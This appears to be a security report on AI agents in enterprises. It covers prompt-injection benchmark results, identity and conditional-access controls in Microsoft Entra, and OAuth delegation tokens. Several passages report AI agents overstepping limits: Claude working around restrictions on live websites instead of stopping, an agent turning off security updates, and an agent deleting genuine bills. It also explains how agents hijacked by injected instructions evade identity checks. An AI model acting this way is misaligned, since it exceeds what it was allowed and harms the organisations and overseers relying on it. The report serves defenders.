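Independent benchmarks disagree. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes 793 browser test runs with handwritten attacks. Its multi-step attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, once the researchers excluded a faulty banking task. The researchers also varied Sonnet 4.6's standing instructions, and it resisted the attacks even when told to follow any notice on the page. They conclude that the resistance comes from the model's training, not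 from defensive instructions.

That is encouraging, but the final comparison had only 16 valid attack runs for each of the two models, and no successes in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Anthropic's April figures also show Sonnet 4.6 failing in 55.41% of cases without safeguards. The most plausible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic used stronger attacks. If so, results from the handwritten attacks are weak evidence of how the model would fare against a determined opponent.

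*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of many kinds of agents, found a much higher average. A language model judge classified 19.6% of the attack runs as compromised, and a simpler automatic check classified 15.4% that way. The average covers both older and recent models, and the agents had no added defences, so it probably overstates the risk in a well-protected product.

*INFUSE* also found that newer or more capable models were not always safer. The judge counted attacks as successful in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Attacks on a weaker model may sometimes fail because the model cannot carry out what the attacker wants.

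### Why a low rate still matters

In November 2025, when its lowest attack success rate was 1.4%, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate "represents meaningful risk", because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%.

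| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat reports figures from February 2026 for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 tries, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Evidently, attacks succeed early in some situations and keep failing in others.

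The formula therefore overestimated the risk in this test, but repeated attempts still made an attack more likely to succeed. Even with safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the risk depends on the setting as well as the model. An attacker who learns from each failure could also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

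Attackers can also reach many people by placing one injection on a popular page. If 100,000 agents read it and it works 0.3% of the time, it will hijack 300 agents on average. This calculation does not require the attempts to be independent, but it does assume that the average success rate applies to this injection. In practice, one injection may fail everywhere while another succeeds often.

These percentages count only cases in which someone attacks the agent, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary task. That risk also depends on how often an agent encounters an injection, which the available studies do not measure. It will be lower for an agent that reads only a company's internal pages than for Mara's agent, which reads email from anyone.

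### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage when nobody is trying to mislead them. Suppose Mara asks her agent to remove duplicate bills from the accounts system, and it deletes two genuine bills because they have the same supplier and amount. Her session allows deletions, so the system accepts them and records them under her name. A filter for injected instructions would not prevent this, because the agent received none.

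An agent may also pursue a goal too literally. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real third-party websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

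Newer models appear to make fewer mistakes of this kind. On OpenAI's internal test of computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with a model called Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to the technology site Tenten. Adding a safeguard called Auto-Review reduced the rates to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra.

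## Can conditional access tell an agent from its user?

Conditional access can tell an agent from its user only if the agent requests tokens under its own identity. An agent in the user's signed-in browser has no identity of its own, so the identity provider applies its rules to the user's account, device and location, and the agent passes whenever she would. An agent on a vendor's servers can look different, but mostly because it connects from an unusual location.

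### What each signal reports

Suppose Mara's company lets staff into its accounts system only if they complete multifactor authentication, use a laptop that meets the company's security standards, connect from a usual location and have a low sign-in risk. Sign-in risk is the identity provider's estimate of how likely it is that someone other than the account's owner is signing in.

The table shows what these signals indicate for three kinds of agent. The last column covers an application that uses the on-behalf-of flow, in which it exchanges Mara's token for one that gives it access to another service with her permissions. The entries are based on how the signals work, not on tests of particular products.

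| Signal | Agent in Mara's own browser | Agent in a browser on a vendor's servers, where Mara has signed in | Application on a vendor's servers, acting on Mara's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Mara | Mara | Mara, though the token also names the application |
| Second factor | Complete, from her earlier sign-in | Complete, from her sign-in to the remote browser | Complete, from her sign-in to the application |
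| Device health | Her managed laptop, which passes | Usually no managed device, so the rule blocks access | Normally the device on which she signed in |
| Location | Hers | The vendor's data centre | Where she signed in |
| Sign-in risk | Low, if she is working as usual | Possibly higher, because the address is unfamiliar | The risk of her own sign-in |

The device health check separates the first two agents most clearly. It covers details such as whether the laptop has current updates and an encrypted disk, but not which program is controlling the browser. A remote browser usually fails the check because the company doesn't manage the machine it runs on, while an agent in Mara's own browser passes because it runs on her laptop.

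Location is less dependable. A company can block addresses that belong to data centres, but this may also block staff whose traffic passes through a privacy service. If the company instead adds an agent vendor's addresses to its trusted list, Mara's agent gets through, and so may anyone else's agent on the same service.

Sign-in risk measures how unusual a sign-in is. The score could rise when Mara travels and signs in from a new IP address, but an agent running on her usual laptop gives no reason to raise it.

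Administrators can also write rules about the device's platform, such as Windows or iOS. Browsers report the platform in a line of text called the user agent string, which any program can change. *Conditional Access*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation with AI-generated summaries, records a new warning that nobody verifies this information. An agent built into an ordinary browser wouldn't need to change the string.

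### When the check happens

The timing of the check creates a second problem. Microsoft explains that Entra ID, its identity provider for Microsoft 365 and many other business applications, evaluates conditional access when it issues or refreshes an access token. Some services also support continuous access evaluation, which can enforce a change sooner after certain events.

Suppose Mara opens the accounts system at nine. Entra checks the rules, and the accounts system then gives her browser its own session cookie. At eleven she starts her agent. The browser sends the same cookie with each of the agent's requests, and the accounts system can accept it without contacting Entra, so conditional access makes no decision about the agent.

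The agent may then open payroll, which Mara has not used that day. This time the browser goes to Entra, which evaluates the rules for payroll. It finds Mara's account, her completed second factor and her healthy laptop, and lets the agent in. An application that renews its tokens during the day triggers further checks, but the result is the same as long as Mara's circumstances don't change.

### Microsoft Entra's three patterns

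Entra goes further than ordinary conditional access by giving agents identities that rules can target. Its documentation describes three ways for an agent to get access. The rules differ among them because conditional access evaluates each token's single subject, the identity that receives the token.

| Pattern | Token's subject | Whom the policy targets | Conditions | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
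| On behalf of a user | The user | Users and groups | The user's circumstances, including location and risk | The usual ones for users, including multifactor authentication |
| With the agent's own identity | The agent identity | Agent identities | Agent risk (preview) | Block |
| With an agent's user account | That account | Agents' user accounts | Agent risk, where the agent runs, device and network (all in preview) | Block, or require a compliant device |

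None of these describes an agent that simply operates Mara's signed-in browser. To Entra, that agent's activity is ordinary user activity.

#### On behalf of a user

This is the most common of the three patterns. Suppose Mara's company builds an invoice assistant that reads files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service. The exchange works like this:

1. Mara signs in to the assistant, and Entra issues a token that is valid only for the assistant.
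2. The assistant needs a file from SharePoint, which would not accept that token.
3. The assistant sends the token to Entra and asks for one that SharePoint will accept. Entra evaluates conditional access again.
4. If Mara satisfies the rules, Entra issues a token for SharePoint with her permissions.

An administrator can set different rules for different services, because each service needs its own token. Payroll could have stricter requirements than SharePoint, for example. But the rule matches Mara and the service, so it would generally apply when she opens payroll herself as well as when her agent does.

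Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* specifies that "network" in the location condition means where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. If the company allows access to SharePoint only from its office, an assistant in a foreign data centre can still meet the condition when Mara has signed in at her desk.

Blocking the assistant's agent identity would not stop it either. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a companion to the log of documentation changes, reports a clarification that policies for agent identities do not cover on-behalf-of traffic. An administrator would need another method, such as blocking users from signing in to the assistant. An agent on a list of blocked agents may therefore still reach company data on a user's behalf.

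#### With the agent's own identity

An agent that compiles a daily sales report may run at night with nobody signed in. It requests a token under its own agent identity, so a policy can target the agent without affecting any employee.

Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists blocking as the only control in this pattern. A person who fails a check can often fix the problem by completing a second factor, but an agent running alone cannot respond to such a prompt. Microsoft describes a policy that blocks every agent identity from all resources, except for agents the company has approved. It recommends starting in report-only mode, which shows what the policy would block without blocking anything.

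Large organisations can approve agents in groups. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that sets its configuration, and a policy can target the blueprint. A policy can also use labels, for example to block every agent marked as handling confidential data. Both methods cover future agents automatically, which saves work but also lets anyone who can create agents from an approved blueprint create approved agents.

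The only condition available is agent risk, an estimate of how likely it is that someone has compromised the agent. Microsoft lists what raises it:

- The agent tries to reach resources outside its normal pattern.
- Its sign-ins suddenly increase.
- It makes failed attempts to gain access.
- A user whose own account is at risk signs in through it.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

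Most of these signs concern which systems an agent accesses and how often. A hijacked agent that normally updates supplier records could change one supplier's bank details without showing any of these signs. Agent risk is therefore better at detecting stolen credentials and agents that start probing other systems than a single harmful action in a system the agent normally uses.

#### With an agent's user account

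Some companies give an agent its own mailbox, calendar and chat access. An administrator creates a user account for the agent and links it to the agent identity. The account becomes the subject of the agent's token.

Agents' user accounts are easy to leave unprotected. A policy for "all users" does not include them, and an administrator cannot add them through group membership. A policy for agent identities does not cover them either, even if it targets the blueprint. A company could require multifactor authentication for all users and block all unapproved agents, and neither policy would apply to an agent with its own user account. Microsoft's zero trust guidance now includes a check for whether policies cover both agent identities and agents' user accounts.

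Farooque (2026) wrote in January, in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, that blocking was the only conditional access option for both kinds of agent account, because agents could not complete multifactor authentication or run on compliant devices. In June, Microsoft released Windows 365 for Agents, which gives agents managed cloud computers. Administrators can now require an agent's user account to work from a compliant one.

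An agent that runs directly on a cloud platform has no device to check, so it can't comply with a device rule, which would block it. Microsoft provides a condition that limits the rule to agents running on a device, but the company then needs a separate policy for agents without one.

### Changes since June 2026

The documentation is still changing so often that advice from early 2026 may be wrong. Conditional access for agents also now requires a paid licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing a company's agents. *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), an entry in the same change log, shows that Microsoft updated its notice in August from saying the licence would soon be required to saying that it is. Rules based on agent risk also require a higher tier of Entra.

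In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Salesforce, would automatically receive Entra identities when a customer connects the platform to Agent 365. It expected to complete the rollout in December. It also reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since Agent 365 launched in May, but this figure does not measure how many of those agents are restricted by a policy.

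The same announcement covers local agents on employees' computers. Microsoft promises that security teams will be able to restrict a risky agent without blocking the employee. This would improve on rules that can only block the employee and her agent together, but it requires the agent to have an identity separate from hers. The announcement includes no test results.

### Requests that bypass the rules

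Conditional access protects only resources that rely on Entra for access. In Microsoft's example, an agent that uses an API key never asks Entra for a token, so no policy applies. This is a large gap, since the Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that API keys are among the most common ways agents authenticate.

The company's rules at Entra don't govern an employee's personal accounts either, such as the private email account into which Mara's agent might copy an invoice. Smaller organisations may have another gap, because the policies don't apply when they use security defaults, Microsoft's preset protections for customers who haven't written their own rules.

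A stolen session cookie also gets around the sign-in check. Token protection, which ties a token to the device that received it, makes a stolen token less useful. According to *Conditional Access*, Microsoft's version for web applications is still in preview and covers only listed applications that reach Azure Resource Manager, the service for managing Azure's cloud resources. Token protection also would not distinguish Mara from her agent, since both use the device the token is tied to.

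### Finding agents inside a company

Sign-in logs help a company find agents that have their own identities. In Entra, an agent identity appears in the log for service principals, which are accounts for software. An agent's user account appears in the log for non-interactive user sign-ins, which happen without a person responding to a prompt. An administrator can filter both logs by agent type.

On-behalf-of activity also appears in the non-interactive log, but it is attributed to the user. An agent in Mara's browser creates the same entries that her own browsing would, and none when it reuses an application's existing session. An administrator who searches for agents and finds none therefore can't conclude that there are none.

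Other tools look for the agent software instead of examining the sign-in. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) lists a guide, added in June, to discovering AI agents through Global Secure Access, Microsoft's service for controlling network traffic. The discovery feature was then in preview. ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* reports that Entra can also detect "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without approval) and block risky ones. Agent 365, announced in November, adds ways to discover agents on employees' computers.

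These methods can help even with a browser agent, because most such agents send page contents to a model on the vendor's servers, and that traffic can reveal which laptops use the service. But the company would need records from the browser or the agent itself to tell which clicks in the accounts system were the agent's.

Companies also have to find agents that nobody uses any more. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a preview policy that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. An abandoned API key, by contrast, may keep working until someone replaces it.

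### Google and Okta

Other providers face the same limits because they use much the same evidence. Google's context-aware access, which controls applications such as Gmail and Drive, can base its rules on the user's identity and location and the device's security. An agent in the user's own browser would match her on all three. Google's rules can also require a browser that the user's company manages. This lets the company decide in advance which agents that browser may contain, though it still does not identify the agent.

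Okta, a large independent identity provider, also offers rules based on users, devices and networks. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, sees the structural difference between Okta and Entra in how they exchange tokens. Within one organisation, Entra's on-behalf-of exchange keeps the user's identity and names the agent in the new token. A service can then distinguish the agent from the user in its own records or rules. But Entra's conditional access evaluates the user, so an administrator cannot use the agent's name to apply a separate sign-in policy to it.

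TrueFoundry also describes Entra's rules on device, location and risk as applying to agents "like any other principal", but Microsoft's own documentation lists risk as the only condition available for an agent identity. A company comparing providers should ask which signals are available for each type of agent account, because a general claim of support for agents may cover only one.

### What administrators can do now

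For agents in employees' browsers, the most useful step is to control the browser. A company can require a managed laptop and a managed browser for its important applications, then use browser policies to turn off built-in agents it has not approved. Conditional access enforces the laptop requirement by refusing other devices. Microsoft (2026) is previewing a version for personal computers, in which staff sign in to a work profile in its Edge browser to reach private company applications.

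Some browser agents, such as Claude in Chrome, are extensions, so a list of permitted extensions determines which of these agents staff can install. The list also helps against attacks such as BragJack, which Ofonagoro described, but not against instructions hidden in an ordinary web page.

Sensitive applications should have separate rules. Mara's company might allow approved agents in its travel booking system but keep payroll and payment approval in a separate browser profile with no agent. It could also require a new sign-in each time someone opens payroll. Microsoft now documents how to do this for private applications that staff reach through its network access service. A new sign-in with a passkey shows that a person was present when the session began, and it interrupts an agent that tries to open the application unnoticed. The agent can still act in the session after the sign-in, so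 keeping the agent out of the payroll profile gives stronger protection.

An administrator can give each agent that the company builds or buys its own identity and block all other agents by default. The policies need to cover agents' user accounts separately. Microsoft's new policy plans, also in preview, may make this easier by applying one set of requirements to both people and agents. For on-behalf-of access, Microsoft recommends a basic policy that requires multifactor authentication from all users for all resources, with no applications exempt. Replacing API keys with Entra tokens brings more of the agents' requests under these rules.

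## How can an agent act for a user under its own identity?

An agent can act for a user under its own identity by presenting a token that identifies both the agent and the user. The service can then apply the user's permissions, set separate rules for the agent and record which agent made the request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the main standard for such tokens. It is complete, but several extensions that agents need are still drafts.

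### Impersonation and delegation

Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the agent receives the user's rights within some context, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user.

An agent in Mara's signed-in browser impersonates her and can do everything her session allows. Impersonation can also be much narrower. For example, an identity provider could issue a token that identifies only Mara, works at one service and expires after a minute. Delegation makes the agent visible, but the company still has to limit the agent's permissions, because a delegated agent can have far more access than it needs.

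### How token exchange works

Suppose Mara's company runs an invoice agent on its own servers. Before the agent can enter bills in the accounts system, it exchanges Mara's token for a new one:

1. Mara signs in to the agent's application. The identity provider issues a token that identifies her and works only for that application.
2. The agent contacts the identity provider's authorization server and proves its own identity.
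3. The agent sends Mara's token as the "subject token" and a token of its own as the "actor token". It also states which service it wants to reach and which scope it needs.
4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Mara. Her token can include a `may_act` field that identifies a party with permission to do so.
5. If the request satisfies the company's policy, the server issues a short-lived token for the accounts system that identifies both Mara and the agent.
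6. The agent presents the new token to the accounts system, which checks it before creating the bill.

Token exchange does not always produce delegation. The actor token is optional, and Jones and colleagues give an example in which a request without one leads to an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends an actor token along with the user's token, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both the user and the agent. A company that buys a product advertised as supporting token exchange should therefore check what the issued tokens contain.

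If the server skipped the proof of identity in step 2, anyone who stole Mara's token could exchange it for tokens to other services. The exchange happens only once, so cancelling Mara's original token does not necessarily cancel the new one. Giving the new token a short lifetime limits how long it can work after her permission ends.

### A sample token for Mara's invoices

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of statements called claims. For Mara's task, its contents might look like this:

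```json
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "accounts-system",
  "scope": "bills.create_draft",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900
}
```

| Field | Meaning | In this token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The server that issued the token | The company's identity provider |
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose authority the agent uses | Mara |
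| `act` (actor) | The party making the request | The invoice agent |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The accounts system |
| `scope` | The permitted operations | Creating draft bills |
| `iat` (issued at) | The time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| `exp` (expiry) | The time after which services should refuse the token | Five minutes later |

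The agent needs a second token to read the invoices in Mara's mailbox, because the first one works only with the accounts system. With both tokens, it can reach two applications, compared with the twelve it could reach through her browser. It cannot approve a payment or change a supplier's bank details, even though Mara can.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a company gateway that accepts delegated tokens from agents. The most common configuration error in this design is checking for the wrong audience during the token exchange. The server checks whether the user's first token was meant for the gateway, but that token's correct audience is the agent's own application. Only the new token is meant for the gateway.

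Many tokens also contain a `client_id`, which identifies the application that requested the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes keeping the `client_id` separate from the actor. This matters when one application runs many agents, because they may all share the same `client_id`.

### Limits finer than a scope

The scope in the sample token allows the agent to create any draft bill, for any supplier and amount. Rich Authorization Requests, a published standard known as RFC 9396, can express narrower limits. They add a field called `authorization_details`, which contains a structured description of the permitted operation. For one of Mara's invoices, it might contain:

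```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "draft_bill",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "supplier": "S-2041",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "max_amount": 1240
  }]
}
```

With this token, the accounts system could refuse a bill for another supplier or for £5,000. This addresses a problem that *Beyond OAuth* describes, where a general payment cap lets an agent pay more than the user asked it to. The accounts system has to define what a `draft_bill` is and check each field, so another vendor's system may need a different description of the same operation.

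How well these limits protect the user also depends on who sets them. If the agent reads a dishonest invoice and requests a token for the supplier and amount on it, the token will authorise payment of the false bill. Someone other than the agent needs to set the limits or check them, for example against a purchase order.

*OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft that uses these structured descriptions for approvals. A bank could refuse an agent's $5,000 transfer until the right person approved that exact transfer. DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software.

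### How an agent proves its own identity

The invoice agent could identify itself to the authorization server with a fixed password or API key, but anyone who copied it could pose as the agent. Workload identity avoids this by identifying a running program by evidence about where and how it runs.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is a widely used standard for giving software its own identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains how SPIRE, the software that implements it, issues an identity. An administrator first registers the invoice agent's expected properties. When the agent asks for its identity document, a SPIRE program on the same machine checks those properties, which may include the computer account the agent runs under and a fingerprint of its software package. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate or signed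 token. Because of this check, another program on the machine cannot get the same document just by asking for it.

The agent can use this document to authenticate to the authorization server, so nobody has to store a permanent password for it. Two programs with SPIFFE identities can also verify each other directly when they connect. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production, which is some evidence that the approach works in practice.

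SPIFFE suits agents on company servers better than it suits an extension in Mara's browser, which runs under her account on her laptop. It identifies the running program, not the instructions the model is following, so the invoice agent would have the same valid identity before and after it read a malicious email.

### Carrying authority to another company

If the invoice agent and the accounts system come from different vendors, Mara would use ordinary OAuth to approve a direct connection between them, and her company's identity provider would have no record of it. Several newer specifications from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, cover this kind of cross-vendor access.

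*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. An application asks its own organisation's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the other organisation's server, then exchanges the grant there for an access token. The second server accepts the grant because the two organisations have already arranged to trust each other's signing keys.

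Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, adapt this method to applications that share an identity provider for single sign-on. In Mara's case, it would work as follows:

1. Mara signs in to the invoice agent through her company's identity provider, and the agent's application receives proof of her identity.
2. The application sends that proof to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the accounts vendor.
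3. If company policy allows the connection, the provider issues the grant.
4. The application exchanges the grant for an access token at the accounts vendor's authorization server.
5. The agent uses the access token to create the bills.

The company can now control the connection centrally. Mara doesn't have to approve access at the accounts vendor, which saves her a step but also gives her one less chance to notice an unwanted connection. The vendor still decides whether to accept the grant and can give the agent less access than it requested.

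The specification does not guarantee that the accounts vendor learns which agent is acting. The grant must identify Mara and the client application, but the actor field is optional. Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for handling an actor token to future extensions. Two products could both follow the specification even if only one records the agent.

### Carrying authority inside one company

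Once a request reaches the accounts vendor, it may pass through separate internal programs that, for example, check the supplier, create the bill and store the attachment. If each program receives Mara's access token, an attacker who takes over any one of them could steal the token or change the request.

In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the vendor replaces a request's access token with an internal token for that one transaction when the request enters its systems. The internal token identifies the user and can include details that must not change during the transaction. For example, when a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares, the token contains the action, the share symbol and the quantity. If an internal program changes 100 to 1,000, it invalidates the token's signature.

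The token in this example lasts six minutes, and no system outside the vendor's trust domain should accept it. Every program that handles the request can log the token's transaction identifier, which also helps with auditing. A thief could still reuse the token before it expires unless the receiving programs keep a record of the identifiers they have already processed. Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that this may be impractical when many copies of a program run at once.

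The basic design identifies the user and the internal program that requested the token, but has no standard place to identify an AI agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes using the actor field for this. The proposal works within the existing format, so a vendor would not need a new type of token.

### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. Suppose the invoice agent uses a separate agent to enter the bills. RFC 8693 can represent this by placing one actor inside another:

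```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bill-entry-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the current request, and the inner one is the agent that acted before it. Jones and colleagues let services consider only the current actor when deciding whether to grant access, and earlier actors are listed for information. If the company stopped trusting the invoice agent, the accounts system could not refuse this request merely because that agent appears earlier in the chain.

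Recording the chain also does not limit what each agent may do. Access should shrink or stay the same at each step, a rule called scope attenuation. If S₀ is the set of permissions Mara grants, S₁ the set the first agent receives and S₂ the set the second receives, the rule requires S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange does not enforce this rule. An agent could request and receive a scope that the previous agent in the chain did not have. An authorization server can refuse such a request, but the standard does not require it to compare the requested scope with the previous agent's.

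Narrowing each permission separately may not be enough either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. The agent may need both permissions, but the token has no rule to stop it from combining them to email a confidential document to an outsider.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources on agent identity, including standards, academic papers and industry reports, and identified delegation chains as one of five major gaps. They found no deployed protocol that could prove, three or four steps along a chain, which person had authorised which agent to take a particular action. They say attenuation is hard to enforce because no token format with a verifiable chain is widely deployed and services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. For example, "write" access may include deletion on one service but not on another.

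By contrast, *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* describes nested actors as a complete and cryptographically secure trail. The disagreement is partly about what the signature proves. The authorization server signs the whole token, so a company that trusts its own server can rely on the chain in the token. But the token does not contain a signature from each agent, so an outsider has to trust the server about the earlier steps. When a request crosses into another organisation, servers along the way may also add, remove or change claims. The gap that Otsuka and colleagues describe is therefore most serious for chains that cross company boundaries.

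*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for extending and checking these chains. The draft has six versions of the rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain each recipient sees. A company may want to prove to a supplier that it authorised an action without revealing every internal agent involved.

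These differences do not yet matter for many organisations. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Baron's survey found a higher share using dedicated agent identities, but the questions differed, so the two surveys do not show a change over time. In Gravitee's survey, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

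### Status of the specifications

Some of these mechanisms are safer to build on than others because they are further along in the IETF's process. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and a working group may then adopt it. When the working group agrees on the text, the draft goes to the IETF's steering group for approval and then to editors for publication. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors update them.

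| Mechanism | Specification by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Jones and colleagues | Published as RFC 8693 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF | Published as RFC 9396 |
| Chaining across domains | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved, with the July 2026 version waiting for editing |
| Transaction Tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Agreed by the working group, with submission to the steering group planned for December 2026 |
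| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Parecki and colleagues | Working group draft, with the May 2026 version due to expire on 22 November |
| Transaction Tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft, May 2026 |
| Actor profile | McGuinness | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains | Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, June 2026 |

The specifications nearest completion carry a user's identity and authority between systems. The three that deal most directly with identifying agents are individual drafts, which may change substantially or never become standards. They also compete with many other proposals, as DeCock mentions one count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed for the IETF's OAuth group.

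### A delegation signed by the user

In token exchange, the authorization server issues the delegated token, and the user may never see it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the user a more direct role. The paper aims to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

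Their design uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary identity token from the user's sign-in. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token signed by the user. It refers to the other two, limits the agent's authority, sets conditions such as an expiry time, and may summarize the goal. A service that trusts the user's identity provider can check all three.

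The agent's description could prevent problems that access rules alone would miss. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor uses an agent that can read only text, and the agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives it access to every record, including a video of a specialist's spoken assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the available information. If the portal had received a description of the agent that included this limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

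South and colleagues do not consider plain-language instructions reliable enough to control access on their own. They suggest having a language model translate the instructions into machine-readable rules, which the user then checks. They leave the accuracy of this translation to future research.

The user's signature would be stronger evidence of consent than a token issued in the background. But signing would require identity providers and services to support a new kind of token, and users to read each delegation carefully enough to notice a bad one. Users who get frequent requests could start approving them without reading, a problem South and colleagues acknowledge for approval prompts in general.

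### What investigators can reconstruct

Suppose Mara's company finds a false bill in the accounts system and wants to know how it got there. The table shows what the system could record in three situations, based on what each credential contains. A real service may log less.

| Question | Agent in Mara's browser | Impersonation token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority was it? | Mara's | Mara's | Mara's |
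| Who made the request? | Apparently Mara | Apparently Mara, unless other fields identify the application | The invoice agent |
| What was the requester allowed to do? | Everything in Mara's session | Whatever the token permitted | Whatever the token permitted |
| Were other agents involved? | Unknown | Unknown | Listed if the token includes earlier actors |
| Is there a record elsewhere? | Perhaps in the browser or at the agent's vendor | At the identity provider, if it logged the exchange | At the identity provider, if it logged the exchange |

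In the first situation, the log shows that someone using Mara's session created the bill at 11:04. She may truthfully deny creating it. Investigators would need records from the browser or the agent's vendor to check her denial, and matching the times might not show who created the bill if she and the agent were both working in the session. The insurers' agents that sign in as human adjusters leave this kind of record.

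An impersonation token leaves a slightly better audit trail. Jones and colleagues note that parts of the identity system may have information about the impersonation that the receiving service lacks. Investigators could compare the identity provider's record of the exchange with the service's log, if both still exist and contain enough detail to match.

With a delegated token, the accounts system can record that the invoice agent created the bill on Mara's behalf. Investigators can then list everything else the agent did, including its work for other employees. The company can also suspend the agent without locking Mara out of her account. If the vendor uses transaction tokens, a shared identifier connects the records of its internal programs.

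Even a complete delegated record does not show why the agent created the bill. Mara may have requested it, the agent may have misread an invoice, or it may have followed hidden instructions in an attacker's email. To distinguish these cases, investigators need the agent's records of her request, the content it read and the actions it chose. Otsuka and colleagues found no common standard for connecting such logs across organisations. They also found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to tools, does not link a tool call to the user consent that justified it.

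### Where delegation falls short

If the accounts system reads only the subject field and ignores the actor field, it will treat the agent's request as Mara's and record it under her name. This can happen without an error message. The rules for transaction tokens, for example, require a program to ignore any claim it does not understand. According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, existing specifications lead to inconsistent representations of actors, which force companies to rely on proprietary conventions. The profile proposes a common structure and processing rules. Until services adopt such rules, a company can route agents' requests through a gateway that records both identities, even if the application behind it does not.

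Delegation also requires an interface that accepts delegated tokens. A supplier's portal may offer only web pages and a login form, as many consumer sites do. An agent can use such a site only through the user's session or password, or through a separate account if the site offers one. The company may have to choose between allowing impersonation there and asking Mara to do that part of the task herself.

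Otsuka and colleagues point out that a prompt injection can hijack a correctly identified agent without affecting its credentials. A malicious email could still lead the invoice agent to create a false draft bill with the sample token. The agent could not use that token to change the supplier's bank details or open payroll, because the token's scope and audience exclude both.

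## How can least privilege be set when the agent's steps are not known in advance?

An organisation can set least privilege for an agent one task at a time, then narrow or extend its permissions as the agent learns what the task involves. Research systems that work this way stop most attacks in tests, but tight limits can keep the agent from finishing much of its work.

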